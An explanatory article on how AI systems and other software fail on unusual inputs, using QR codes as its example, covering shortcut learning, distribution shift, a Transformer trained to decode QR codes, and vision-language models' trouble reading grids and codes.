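# How AI systems and other software fail on unusual inputs such as QR codes, and how to test for it

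## What makes an input unusual, and why reliable systems fail on it

Computer systems often handle familiar kinds of input almost perfectly and then fail on an unfamiliar one. For example, an AI assistant that answers questions about photographs might nearly always be right when asked for the price of the soup on a restaurant menu or the total with tax on a receipt. A diner then photographs the QR code on the table, a square grid of black and white cells that encodes a web address, and asks where it leads. The assistant replies with a plausible address that contains the restaurant's name but is not the one in the code.

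The assistant failed because it had been trained on very few pictures of QR codes. The photograph was sharp and the question was clear, and a neural network can learn to read QR codes if it is trained on enough of them.

A *distribution* is the range of inputs a system receives, together with how often each kind occurs. An *out-of-distribution input* is a kind of input that was absent or very rare in the data developers used to train or test the system. *AP-OOD* (2026), a paper on detecting such inputs, uses the example of a cooking recipe given to a language model trained to summarise news articles. The label depends on the system, so a QR code is an ordinary input for a QR scanner even if it is unusual for other systems.

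*Robustness* is the degree to which a system keeps working correctly when its inputs or conditions change. A system is *brittle* if it is reliable on ordinary inputs but performs much worse on unusual ones. A system that is mediocre at everything isn't brittle in this sense, and it may be less dangerous because people keep checking its work.

The invented web address is also a *silent failure*, a wrong output with no sign that anything went wrong. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, lists rare edge cases among the causes of overconfident wrong predictions. The assistant could instead have told the diner that it cannot read QR codes. This would be *abstention*, which means declining to answer, or handing the case to a person, when the system cannot handle an input reliably. Abstention has a drawback, since an assistant that declined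 every picture would never be wrong but would be useless. It also depends on the system recognising that an input is unfamiliar, and the system can misjudge this.

To count failures, a tester needs a *test oracle*, which is any means of telling whether an output is correct. An ordinary decoding program can serve as the oracle for a QR code. For a menu meant to suit a fussy eater, the best oracle may be another person's opinion.

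### Two routes to failure

In hand-written software, a programmer specifies what to do with each input, and the program can reach a case for which nobody wrote a rule. Suppose the programmer of a receipt reader had only seen currencies with two decimal places, so the program treats the last two digits of every amount as cents. It would read the price of a 1,200-yen lunch in Tokyo as 12.00. Two rules can also conflict. Suppose one part of the program takes the number printed beside the word "total" and another takes the largest number on the receipt. They agree on every card payment, but if somebody pays for a 12-euro lunch with a 50-euro note and the receipt shows the cash received, the first part returns 12 and the second returns 50. A careful reader of the code could in principle find both mistakes before any customer did.

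A learned system has no such list of rules to read. Training adjusts a function until its outputs match the right answers on a collection of examples, which constrain the function only for similar inputs. The function still computes an output for any other grid of pixels, but nothing in the training determines what that output will be.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a toy problem. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers changed the positions, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to use the shapes' locations and ignore their appearance.

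The network could have classified the training pictures correctly in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Testing it on pictures with the same layout cannot show which rule it uses. Position was a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Classifiers of real photographs use backgrounds and textures as shortcuts. Which rule a network learns also depends on its design. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors across the whole picture, could not have learned to use position in this case.

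Several models can therefore be about equally accurate on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data. This is called underspecification, because the data leave more than one solution open. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a method that deliberately trains multiple models of this kind. The paper concludes that picking the model with the best score on familiar data is not a reliable way to find the one that will work well on unfamiliar data, although it acknowledges that other researchers have suggested otherwise. It also warns that a good score on unfamiliar data can be luck.

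### Error under two distributions

Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, use the example of a spam filter trained on somebody's work mailbox. The owner copies its settings to a home computer, where many personal messages look like spam to a filter that has only learned from professional ones. Call the distribution of training examples P and the distribution in deployment Q. For a model h, the expected error under each is

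err(h, P) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

err(h, Q) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from Q

where x is an input, y the right answer, and ℓ equals 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. Each quantity is then just the probability of a mistake. A test on a large random sample from P gives a good estimate of err(h, P). It gives no such estimate of err(h, Q): as *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains, the inequality behind the standard guarantee (Hoeffding's) does not hold across two distributions.

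The assistant shows why. Let A be menus and receipts, B be QR codes, and a and b the model's error rates on each. Assume that the pictures within each group look the same in testing and in use. Then

err(h, P) = P(A)·a + P(B)·b

err(h, Q) = Q(A)·a + Q(B)·b

If the test set has no QR codes, P(B) is zero and b drops out of the first line. The measured error can then be 1% whether the model reads every QR code or none. If a fifth of the pictures in actual use are QR codes, the true error is somewhere between 0.8% and 20.8%, and the test result doesn't narrow that range.

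Theorists can recover a guarantee by adding assumptions. An early bound, which Redko and colleagues take from Ben-David and colleagues (2007), has the form

err(h, Q) ≤ err(h, P) + d(P, Q) + c

Here d is twice the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of inputs, and c measures how far the right answers differ between the two settings. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a word that used to signal a negative opinion becoming slang for something good. For the assistant, the right answers stay the same, so c is zero, while d is 0.4. The bound then limits the error to 41%, which is a weak guarantee. If QR codes made up half of all pictures, the bound would exceed 100% and rule out nothing.

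Later bounds use a finer measure of distance that depends on the class of models being considered. They also include the error of the single model that performs best across both settings, and a tester usually needs some labelled examples from deployment to estimate that error.

A model that does well on P can fail on Q even when the inputs in P and Q look alike. Redko and colleagues retell an example from Ben-David and colleagues (2010) in which the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. P contains the odd-numbered points, whose right answer is always 0, and Q contains the even-numbered points, whose right answer is always 1. The model can only choose a cut-off, answering 1 to the left of it and 0 to the right. A cut-off at the far left gets every point in P right and nearly every point in Q wrong, although the two sets interleave so finely that no stretch of the line holds many more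 points from one than from the other. More examples from P would not help. Real data are rarely arranged this way, so the example proves only that some further assumption is necessary, not how often models fail this badly.

### How an average hides a weakness

Suppose now that the test set does include QR codes, in their true proportion. The assistant makes mistakes on 1% of ordinary pictures and 97% of QR codes, and QR codes make up 0.1% of traffic. The total error is

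0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 97% = 1.096%

So a nearly complete inability to read QR codes moves the headline figure from 1.00% to about 1.10%. The same model looks very different as the mix changes:

| Share of QR codes in traffic | Total error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% |
| 0.1% | 1.10% |
| 1% | 1.96% |
| 10% | 10.6% |
| 50% | 49.0% |

A tester would struggle to notice the first step. A sample of 10,000 pictures would contain about ten QR codes, and the model would make about 110 errors on the sample, compared with about 100 for a model without the weakness. Chance alone changes a count like that by about ten in either direction.

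Developers who are trying to lower the average error rate also have good reason to leave QR codes for later. Halving the errors on ordinary pictures lowers the average by half a percentage point, while bringing the error rate on QR codes down to that of ordinary pictures lowers it by less than a tenth of a point.

An overall score can hide a medical imaging model's poor performance on clinically important subsets of cases, because larger subsets dominate the score. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports performance differences of up to 20% on such subsets. The weak subsets tended to be rare and to have poor labels, subtle visual features or misleading correlations.

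The obvious remedy is to report a separate score for each kind of input, but testers must first know what the kinds are. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) describes current standard practice as dividing cases by recorded attributes such as age and sex, and tests software that proposes subgroups where no labels exist. If the assistant's logs record the phone model and the time of day but not whether a picture contained a QR code, splitting the results by every recorded attribute may still miss the weakness.

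### Rare, malformed and hostile inputs

Unusual inputs reach a system for different reasons, and the right response depends on which.

Rare natural inputs are valid and meaningful but seldom turn up. A user who submits a handwritten menu, a receipt in yen or the QR code on the table isn't trying to cause trouble, and reasonably wants a correct answer or, failing that, an abstention. For these inputs, the arithmetic above is a fair guide to overall risk if the tester knows the proportions and they stay roughly stable. The severity of each mistake still matters, since a rare input can be the one with the most at stake.

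Malformed inputs break the rules of their own format. Examples include an image file that stops halfway through and a form with letters in the price field. Often no correct answer exists, and the system should reject the input with a clear message and keep serving other users. Faults in other software commonly cause these inputs, so they can arrive in bulk. For example, a bad update to a phone's camera app could turn a one-in-a-million error into one that affects every file from that phone.

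An attacker chooses inputs because they make the system fail, however rare those inputs were in the past. An attacker who finds that the assistant misreads QR codes can send only QR codes, and the error on that traffic is 97%. In the notation above, the attacker picks Q after seeing the model. A low average error is no defence against this, so a developer has to consider how badly the system would fail on the worst input the attacker could send.

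An image can be unusual in more than one way. If a fraudster sticks a new QR code over a restaurant's own, the new code is well-formed but both rare and hostile.

### When the training data is most of the web

A researcher can define "out of distribution" for a classifier trained on a fixed set of pictures. *LUNA* (2023), a framework for analysing language models, gives the usual definition, which counts an input x as "in" if its probability under the training distribution is at least a chosen threshold λ, and as "out" if it is lower. Applying this definition to a large language model requires access to the training distribution, but *LUNA* notes that the data are often inaccessible or too large to explore. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) adds that training on broad and varied web data has blurred the boundary between "in" and "out".

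A QR code, for example, may be familiar to a model as an image but almost new to it as something to read. A model trained on web images has presumably seen a great many QR codes on posters and packaging, but probably far fewer next to the text they encode, though outsiders cannot check either guess.

In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) study vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text. They define an unusual input by how well training covered an object's meaning, arguing that it no longer makes sense to define it by unseen categories for these models. They look for weak coverage in objects that are marginal to the scene or appear in an untypical form. Since they cannot observe coverage directly, they use other image-text models to score how well each picture matches its label, and people then check the selected cases. The resulting benchmark has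 about 40,000 yes-or-no items, and the ten models tested did markedly worse on it than on ordinary data. Some of that drop probably comes from the selection method, because pictures that are hard for several image-text models are likely to be hard for others. As a separate check, Lin and colleagues report negligible overlap in meaning between their items and the training data of open-source models.

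Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers on transparency in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the index changed its indicators and added companies in between. Training data was among the subjects the developers disclosed least about. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers cannot tell whether a model scored well because it is robust or because it had already seen much of the test.

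Researchers have found partial solutions to this problem. One, which *LUNA* describes, is to test on material published after the model's training data ends. Such tests become outdated as new models appear, and recent material isn't necessarily unusual, since last week's football report reads much like last year's. Another is to use a small model and control all of its training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a model from scratch, one character at a time, on TinyStories, a collection of stories that GPT-4 generated and that should contain no spelling mistakes. Because the training data contains essentially no typos, the experimenters can add one typo to each of a chosen share of the words and know exactly how far they have moved from that data. The drawback is that the model is much simpler than those in practical use.

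Even complete access to the training data would not show which inputs a system will receive once deployed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, notes that the data a deployed language model receives can depend on the model's own behaviour, since a user who gets a confusing reply will type something different next. The book likens robustness in this setting to monitoring a moving system rather than certifying a fixed one. A tester can still measure b directly, without access to the training data, by giving the assistant a few hundred QR codes and comparing its answers with a decoder's.

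## A neural network trained to read QR codes

QR codes suit experiments on unusual inputs because software can generate any number of them and the right answer to each is certain. In *Learning Moderately Input-Sensitive Functions*, Yoda, Kawamoto and Kera (2025) trained a small neural network only to decode QR codes, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. The network read most ordinary codes correctly, including some too damaged for a conventional reader. But it failed on 97% of a set of undamaged codes because their text lacked an ending such as ".com".

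### How a QR code stores text

The International Organization for Standardization publishes the QR code standard. ISO (2024) replaced the third edition, ISO (2015). The smallest code, version 1, has 21 cells, called modules, on each side. Each later version adds four modules per side, up to 177 for version 40.

Three corners of a QR code each hold a finder pattern, which is a dark square inside a light ring inside a dark ring. Any straight line through the pattern's centre crosses dark, light, dark, light and dark stretches whose widths are in the ratio 1:1:3:1:1. A scanner looks for that ratio to find the code and work out which way up it is. Most of the remaining grid is the encoding region, which carries the text.

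To fill that region, an encoder turns the text into bits and cuts them into groups of eight, called codewords. Lower-case text takes eight bits per character. If the text is short, the encoder fills the remaining space with standard padding. It then uses Reed-Solomon coding to compute extra codewords that a QR reader can use to repair damage.

In a simplified version, the message is two numbers, 3 and 5. The sender plots them as heights at positions 1 and 2, draws a straight line through them, and reads off the line's heights at positions 3 and 4, which are 7 and 9. The sender then transmits 3, 5, 7, 9. If 3, 5, 8, 9 arrives, three of the points still lie on one line and the 8 doesn't, so the receiver can change it back to 7. The two extra numbers let the receiver correct one error without knowing in advance where it is.

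Now suppose two numbers are wrong and the receiver gets 3, 6, 8, 9. No three of these points lie on a line, so the receiver can detect the damage but can't repair it, and should reject the message. Two errors can also happen to line up with a correct number, as in 3, 6, 9, 9. The receiver would then change the last number to 12 and accept the wrong message.

QR codes use the same principle with more complicated arithmetic. The encoder treats the data codewords as the coefficients of a polynomial, divides it by a fixed polynomial, and appends the remainder as the correction codewords. As in the toy version, repairing one wrong codeword at an unknown position takes two correction codewords. The number is the same whether one bit of that codeword is wrong or all eight.

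Whoever makes the code chooses one of four correction levels, L, M, Q and H, which allow a reader to recover roughly 7%, 15%, 25% and 30% of the codewords. Yoda and colleagues did most of their tests on version 3 codes at level L. Such a code has 29 modules on each side and 70 codewords, of which 55 hold data and 15 are for correction. The standard limits the number t of wrong codewords that a reader may repair, when it doesn't know their positions, by

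2t ≤ d − p

where d is the number of correction codewords and p is the number held back purely to detect damage. Here d is 15 and p is 1, so t is 7.

ISO reserves some correction codewords for error detection to make misdecoding less likely. The smallest level L code has seven correction codewords, enough to repair three errors, but the standard permits only two repairs and keeps three codewords for detection. The designers gave up some ability to repair damage so that readers would more reliably abstain from decoding bad codes.

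Masking and format information also matter for the experiment. Before printing, the encoder inverts some of the data modules according to one of eight fixed patterns, called masks, because large blank areas and accidental copies of the finder pattern would make the code harder to scan. It tries all eight, adds up penalty points for undesirable features in each result, and keeps the mask with the lowest total. It also prints two copies of the format information, a 15-bit string. Two of those bits give the correction level, three give the mask, and ten protect the other five against damage. A conventional reader first reads the format information, then undoes the mask, collects the codewords, repairs them if it can, and turns the data back into text.

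Suppose somebody inverts 20 randomly chosen bits in a version 3, level L code. The encoding region has 597 bits to choose from: 560 in the codewords, 30 in the two copies of the format information and 7 left over. Any one codeword escapes all 20 flips with a probability of about 0.76, so the number of damaged codewords is, on average,

70 × (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17

That is far more than the seven a reader can repair.

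### The experiment

Yoda and colleagues chose QR codes because the right answer is moderately sensitive to small changes in the input. An image classifier should usually give the same answer if a few pixels change, while a program that does arithmetic should give a different answer if any digit changes. QR decoding falls between these cases, since a reader should give the same answer despite damage but a different one if a single letter of the text changes. In a version 3, level L code, changing one letter alters about 62 modules on average, and almost all of them must be in the correction codewords because the letter itself has only eight bits.

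The network was a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It had six encoder layers and six decoder layers, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers took domain names from Tranco, a public ranking of popular domains, and generated 500,000 codes for training and 1,000 for testing, using names that were not in the training set. The network received each code as a string of 0s and 1s and had to output the domain name. An answer counted as correct only if every character matched. For comparison, the researchers ran pyzbar, a Python package that uses the open-source ZBar decoder.

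The network therefore never had to find a code in a photograph, straighten it, or decide which cells were dark. The results cover only the decoding step in one small model, so we can't use them to estimate how often a phone camera would fail or how well a general-purpose model would read a picture of a QR code.

The order of the bits made some difference. The researchers tried four ways of turning the square grid into a string, and success on version 3 codes ranged from 90.2% to 95.5%. The order closest to the standard's zigzag layout of the bits worked best.

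The researchers then trained a separate network for each combination of version and mask, always at level L. Averaged over the eight masks, the networks read 98.3% of version 1 codes, 94.8% of version 2 and 93.9% of version 3. These results are impressive for networks that had to learn the format from examples, but the networks would make very poor scanners. A conventional decoder that receives the correct bits always returns the correct text, while the version 3 networks misread about one in sixteen undamaged codes.

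### Damage beyond the repair limit

Yoda and colleagues next damaged the test codes by flipping random bits in the encoding region. They also derived a formula for the probability that standard error correction succeeds after a given number of flips. Up to seven flips, it always succeeds, since seven flips can't damage more than seven codewords. For larger numbers, the formula gives the following values for a version 3, level L code:

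| Random flips | Chance that standard correction succeeds |
|---|---|
| 7 | 100% |
| 8 | about 59% |
| 9 | about 24% |
| 10 | about 8% |
| 20 | practically 0% |

The network had a higher success rate than both this theoretical value and pyzbar when there were more than nine flips. With nine or fewer, a range that includes all the damage the format is guaranteed to repair, the conventional method was at least as good. The results were similar when the researchers instead turned random 3-by-3 squares completely dark, and the network did better than pyzbar when there were more than four squares.

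The network could beat the mathematical limit because the limit applies to a decoder that must work for any text, and the network dealt only with domain names. Yoda and colleagues suggest that it learned regularities in the names, such as the way consonants and vowels tend to alternate, and used them to fill in what the damage had destroyed.

Padding probably explains part of the network's success too. A version 3, level L code has room for 53 characters, and most domain names are much shorter. For example, the network recovered kawa-lab.org after 20 flips. That name's 12 characters would occupy 96 of the 597 bits in a code of this size, so 20 random flips would change only about three bits of the name. Many of the other flips would land in the padding, where Reed-Solomon decoding has to count them as errors but a network that outputs only the name can ignore them.

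When the researchers added random flips and dark squares to the training codes, the network read substantially more of the damaged test codes correctly, and its wrong answers came closer to the right ones. Adding troublesome inputs to the training data is the obvious remedy for brittleness, and it worked here because the researchers knew exactly what kinds of damage the test would contain.

### Undamaged codes with unusual text

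The most revealing tests used undamaged codes. Yoda and colleagues made eight sets of 5,000 codes, all of version 3 and level L with the same mask. Each text was two words run together, followed in seven of the sets by an ending such as ".com" or ".org". As before, the network was trained on ordinary domain names.

| Text in the code | Correct |
|---|---|
| English words | 99.5% |
| German words | 97.1% |
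| Swahili words | 96.6% |
| English words with their letters shuffled | 95.3% |
| Random letters | 94.4% |
| English words, each with one wrong letter | 88.1% |
| English words with digits for letters ("c4t" for "cat") | 72.5% |
| English words with no ending ("pianofox") | 3.0% |

The network scored 94.4% on random letters, surprisingly close to the 95.5% it achieved on real domain names with this mask. It had evidently learned a fairly general rule for turning bits into letters, rather than just memorising common words.

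The network had more trouble with misspelled words than with random letters, even though misspelled words looked more like its training data. It read "acrfreedoz.io" as "acrfreedom.io" and "ordbrowqer.cc" as "ordbrowser.cc". This is probably because "freedoz" is one letter away from "freedom", while a random string has no familiar word close to it. The network didn't correct every misspelling, though, and it read "yelloqnobe.io" exactly as written.

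Yoda and colleagues attribute the lower score for digits to their rarity in the training names. The score collapsed on names without an ending because the network had trained only on domain names, which always have one. In most cases it added an ending to "pianofox" and names like it. The rule that every text has an ending is a shortcut, like using the positions of the stars and moons.

The ordinary test set could not have exposed this failure, because every name in it also had an ending such as ".com". A developer who looked only at that result would have reported a success rate of 95.5%, which would have been accurate for domain names. But people also use QR codes for payments and airline tickets, where plenty of the text has no such ending, and the failure would appear on the first day of that use.

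### When two masks dominate the training data

In those experiments, every code that a network met had the same mask. Yoda and colleagues had first tried something more realistic, in which the encoder chose the mask by its usual penalty score. Two of the eight masks then accounted for about 90% of the training codes. The researchers tested the resulting network on 1,000 codes with each mask:

| Mask | Share of training codes | Correct |
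|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 59.6% |
| 1 | 60.6% | 92.8% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 49.1% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 29.1% | 90.9% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 50.7% |
| 6 | 2.4% | 68.8% |
| 7 | 1.1% | 54.2% |

The imbalance may come from the padding. Short names leave most of a version 3 code filled with the same padding, so the penalty score would tend to favour the same masks.

Even mask 7, one of the rare masks, had about 5,500 training codes, but the network still failed on nearly half of the test codes that used it. The number of examples didn't fully explain the scores, since mask 2 had the lowest score despite having more examples than masks 0, 5 and 7.

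The overall score depends heavily on the choice of test set. The eight scores average 66.3% (the paper prints 68.3%, which doesn't match its own figures). If the researchers had let the encoder choose the masks in the test codes as well, the common masks would have dominated and the score would have been about 89%, hiding the model's weakness on the rarer masks. Scoring each mask separately is easy because the QR standard lists them, but no such list exists for the contents of ordinary photographs.

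Telling the masks apart was not the network's problem. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a Transformer only to identify the mask, using 100,000 codes with each mask, and it was right on all 8,000 test codes. They therefore assumed for the main experiments that the mask was already known and trained one network for each. This workaround is sensible, but it required someone who knew that masks existed. A conventional reader can handle any mask, however rare, because it reads the mask number from the format information and undoes the mask by a fixed rule.

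### Why the wrong answers look right

Yoda and colleagues tested which parts of a code the network was using by flipping bits only in the data codewords of some test codes and only in the correction codewords of others. Errors in the data codewords sharply reduced the success rate, but errors in the correction codewords made almost no difference.

They also trained networks on version 2 codes at all four correction levels, using the same names each time. A conventional reader tolerates much more damage at level H than at level L, as pyzbar's results clearly showed. The networks did about equally well at every level. They did not use the part of the code meant for repairing damage, even after training on damaged codes.

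A network trained on undamaged codes can learn to ignore the correction codewords because the data codewords already determine the name. It is less clear why a network trained on damaged codes would also ignore them, since they could have given it the right answer. One possible explanation is that each correction bit depends on many data bits at once. Yoda and colleagues cite theoretical work that found such highly sensitive relationships hard for neural networks to learn, but they did not examine the network's internal workings, so this explanation remains a guess.

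What the network did have was the data bits and the regularities of domain names, and its errors reflect both. The paper prints three of its mistakes on undamaged codes:

- "doggettinc.com" became "doggetting.com"
- "elalmanaque.com" became "elalmanique.com"
- "dtv2009.gov" became "dtv2008.gov"

In all three, the right and wrong characters differ by a single bit in the standard encoding of text. For example, "c" is 01100011 and "g" is 01100111. The researchers think the network took the "inc" in the first name as part of the word "getting". A slight misreading of one bit and a preference for familiar words would both push it towards that answer. The correction codewords for the two names differ in dozens of places, so using them would have shown the network which name was right.

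### Refusing and guessing

After 20 random flips, pyzbar returned nothing, while the network always returned an answer. Some answers were correct, such as "casino-x-dawn.bet" and "slotsyps.info". Others were wrong by one letter, such as "dedicom.global" for "delicom.global".

note.nkmk.me's *Detect and Read Barcodes and QR Codes with ZBar in Python* explains that pyzbar returns an empty list when it detects no code, so a program that uses the package can easily check for a failure. An empty list doesn't show whether the code was damaged or the picture had no code in it, but it stops the program from opening the wrong page. The network's output includes no such signal. This makes its failure silent, because "dedicom.global" looks as much like a domain name as "delicom.global" does.

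Reed-Solomon decoding can also fail silently, as the toy example with 3, 6, 9, 9 showed, but in a real code this is extremely unlikely. Suppose that damage has scrambled a version 3, level L code completely, so that its 70 codewords are effectively random. A standard reader will accept it only if it happens to lie within seven codewords of some valid code. The probability is about

C(70, 7) × 255⁷ / 256¹⁵ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹¹

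where C(70, 7) is the number of ways to choose seven codewords out of 70. That is roughly one chance in 16 billion. The network, by comparison, gave a wrong answer to about one in twenty codes that had no damage at all.

Yoda and colleagues point out that even the network's wrong answers tended to be close to the correct text. To measure similarity, they counted the single-character edits separating two strings, divided by the length of the longer one, and subtracted the result from 1, so identical strings score 100%. After 20 flips, a large proportion of the answers scored above 80%. This score is reasonable for studying what the network had learned, but it is a poor measure of whether an address is usable. A 12-character address with one wrong letter scores 92% but leads to a different website, or to none.

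Whether a guess is better than no answer depends on how the result will be used. Someone trying to identify a scratched label in a warehouse might find a near miss useful, because they can compare it with the stock list. A payment app should reject the code and ask the customer to scan it again.

A developer could also have both by checking the network's guesses. Any QR encoder can turn the guessed text back into a code, and a program can count the modules that differ between the new code and the scanned one. If the scanned code is undamaged, a correct guess gives no differences and a guess with one wrong letter gives about 62. If the scanned code has 20 flipped bits, the counts are 20 and about 78. At that level of damage, a program that rejected every guess with more than 40 differences should therefore keep most of the network's correct guesses and discard nearly all of the wrong ones,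 including "pianofox.com". The check uses the correction codewords that the network ignored.

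## Vision-language models shown QR codes and other odd images

The network that Yoda and colleagues trained received each module as a 0 or 1. A general-purpose assistant receives a photograph and must extract the modules before it can decode them. Vision-language models process images in a way that suits most questions but makes this extraction difficult.

### From pixels to words

Most vision-language models consist of an image encoder, a language model and a small layer that connects the two. Image and patch sizes vary, but a model might shrink every picture to 336 by 336 pixels and cut it into square patches 14 pixels wide, which gives 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in all.

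The encoder turns the colour values in each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then repeatedly updates each vector using the others. After these updates, the vector for a patch of brown crust can indicate that the patch is part of a pizza. The connecting layer then converts the vectors into the form the language model uses for words. *OCRBench* (2023), an early test of how well these models read text in pictures, compares this step to tokenization, in which a language model splits text into short units called tokens.

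The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. It calculates the probability of each possible next token from the image vectors, the question and the answer so far, and these probabilities also depend on what it has learned about language. If the menu beside the code is headed "Bella Roma" and the answer so far is "https://www.", "bellaroma" is a likely continuation even if the vectors contain no usable information about the code.

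The language model receives only the image information that the encoder keeps, and encoders often learn what to keep by matching pictures to captions. A caption like "flyer with a QR code" fits every such flyer equally well, so this training does little to teach the encoder to distinguish one code from another.

### When every module counts

If a version 3 code, which is 29 modules wide, filled the whole picture in this example, each patch would cover about one and a half modules. In a photograph of a restaurant table, the code might take up a quarter of the picture's width, and its 841 modules would then be spread over 36 patches, or about 23 per patch. A vector has enough numbers to record 23 black-or-white values, but the encoder would have to learn to do so. If the code took up only a tenth of the width, each module would be barely wider than a pixel, and shrinking the picture would already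 have blurred many of them together. This is less of a problem for models that accept larger pictures or process them in tiles.

A menu is still readable if a model gets 3% of its letters wrong, but a QR code usually isn't. Suppose that a model reads each module of a version 3, level L code correctly with a fixed probability, that its mistakes are independent, and that an ordinary program then does the error correction. If the format information is intact, the chance of recovering the text is as follows:

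| Modules read correctly | Chance of recovering the text |
|---|---|
| 99.5% | 99% |
| 99% | 83% |
| 98% | 16% |
| 97% | 1% |

Real mistakes would probably be worse than this, because they wouldn't be independent. If a model skips a column, the rest of the row shifts, and about half of the shifted modules will be wrong. Without the separate program, the model would also have to do the rest of the decoding itself.

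A brief search found no published measurements of how often general-purpose models decode QR codes or barcodes. The calculation is a reason to expect decoding failures, but it doesn't show how often they happen.

Results for ordinary text are easier to find. Roboflow, which sells computer-vision software, ranks models in its *OCR Benchmark*, with results last updated on 19 November 2026. The results come from a single preliminary run per model, and none of the example tasks involves a QR code. The top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 99.1% on transcription, where a near miss earns partial credit. It scored 85.2% on single readings that had to match exactly, such as the number on an animal's ear tag or the value on a five-dial electricity meter. A web address also has to be read exactly. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the pictures differ as well as the scoring.

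### Handing the code to a decoder

A developer can avoid most of these failures by giving the assistant a conventional decoder as a tool. When a question depends on a QR code, the model first writes a short structured request for the decoder. The surrounding software runs the decoder on the original full-resolution photograph and returns the text for the model to use in its reply. The model then only needs to detect from the encoder's vectors that the picture contains a code, which is much easier than reading it.

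This arrangement can still fail if the model doesn't call the decoder, miscopies a long address, or guesses when the decoder returns nothing. The developer can prevent all three by running the decoder on every picture before the model starts, displaying the decoder's output directly, and showing a fixed message when a code is present but unreadable.

The decoder also receives unusual inputs, such as photos from camera glasses. Phone users can move the camera until a scan works, but someone wearing camera glasses takes one picture, often from an angle and while moving. *EgoQR* (Moslehpour, Shenoy and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Meta built for this situation. In one of the paper's examples, a diner's glasses read the QR code for a menu so that an AI model can recommend dishes.

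The system first shrinks the photograph to 576 by 432 pixels and uses a small neural network to find any codes in it. It then cuts each code, with a margin, out of the full-resolution photograph and tries to decode it with a program built on ZXing, an open-source barcode library. If that fails, it tries inverting the colours, resizing the image, adjusting the contrast, and thickening or thinning the dark areas. As a last resort for small codes, a second network sharpens the image. The system stops as soon as one attempt succeeds. If the picture contains several codes, it gives priority to one that the wearer is pointing at or holding.

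To test it, participants took 528 pictures in the course of their daily lives, containing 697 codes. The results for the whole process, from finding the code to reading it, were:

| System | Codes read |
|---|---|
| EgoQR | 66% |
| Dynamsoft (commercial) | 50% |
| WeChat | 44% |
| pyzbar | 42% |
| ZXing alone | 17% |

Moslehpour and colleagues report a relative gain of 34% over Dynamsoft, or 16 percentage points. They collected the pictures themselves, so an outside test might give a smaller gain. The gain over ZXing alone is larger, but ZXing was also at a disadvantage because it couldn't handle several codes in one picture.

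EgoQR found 94% of the codes but decoded only 71% of those, mostly because the rest were small or dense. For codes larger than 100 by 100 pixels, the decoding rate was above 79%. The network that finds codes was less reliable on decorative designs, which were rare in its training images.

A wearer will therefore often get no address, but the system is designed to report that it found no code or that the code is unclear, and to suggest taking another picture. A restaurant assistant that called pyzbar on the same pictures would get no result for more than half of the codes, so what it did next would matter a great deal.

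### Shapes and words that people find easy

People can't read QR codes either, but other researchers have tested models on pictures that people find easy. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) introduced BlindTest, a set of seven simple tasks that includes counting the points where two lines cross and deciding whether two circles overlap. They drew the pictures themselves, so the models could not have memorised the answers from the web.

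The four models averaged 58%, compared with 24% for random guessing and an expected human score of 100%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 78%. GPT-4o counted line crossings correctly only 42% of the time. It also sometimes misjudged whether two circles touched when the gap between them was as wide as a circle's radius.

In the test with rings like those of the Olympic logo, all four models counted five overlapping circles correctly at least 83% of the time, but three of them fell below 40% with six circles. When a picture had more than five circles and Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted, it answered "five" in 99.74% of cases. It seems to have defaulted to the number of rings in the Olympic logo.

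The grid task is closest to a QR code. The models had to count the rows and columns of a table with three to ten of each. They got both numbers right for 34% of empty tables, but their accuracy nearly doubled when each cell contained a word. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on documents, in which tables are rarely empty. A QR code has no words in its cells and at least 21 rows.

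Those models are now more than two years old. A separate test, GridProbe, examines some of the same things in newer models. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, marked one cell on a board from Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, and asked models for its row and column. They gave each board both as a picture and as a grid of text symbols, and also tried pictures with numbered rows and columns.

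| Model | Picture | Picture with numbers | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| GPT-6.1 | 89.7% | 97.9% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 29.6% | 88.8% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 23.3% | 75.4% | 83.3% |

The two commercial models can locate things in a grid, and they do it much better than the open ones. But GPT-6.1 still gave the wrong position about one time in ten when the board had no numbers along its edges, and a QR code has none. These percentages can't go straight into the earlier table, because locating one marked cell is a different task from reading hundreds of modules, but they suggest that 99.5% is a demanding standard.

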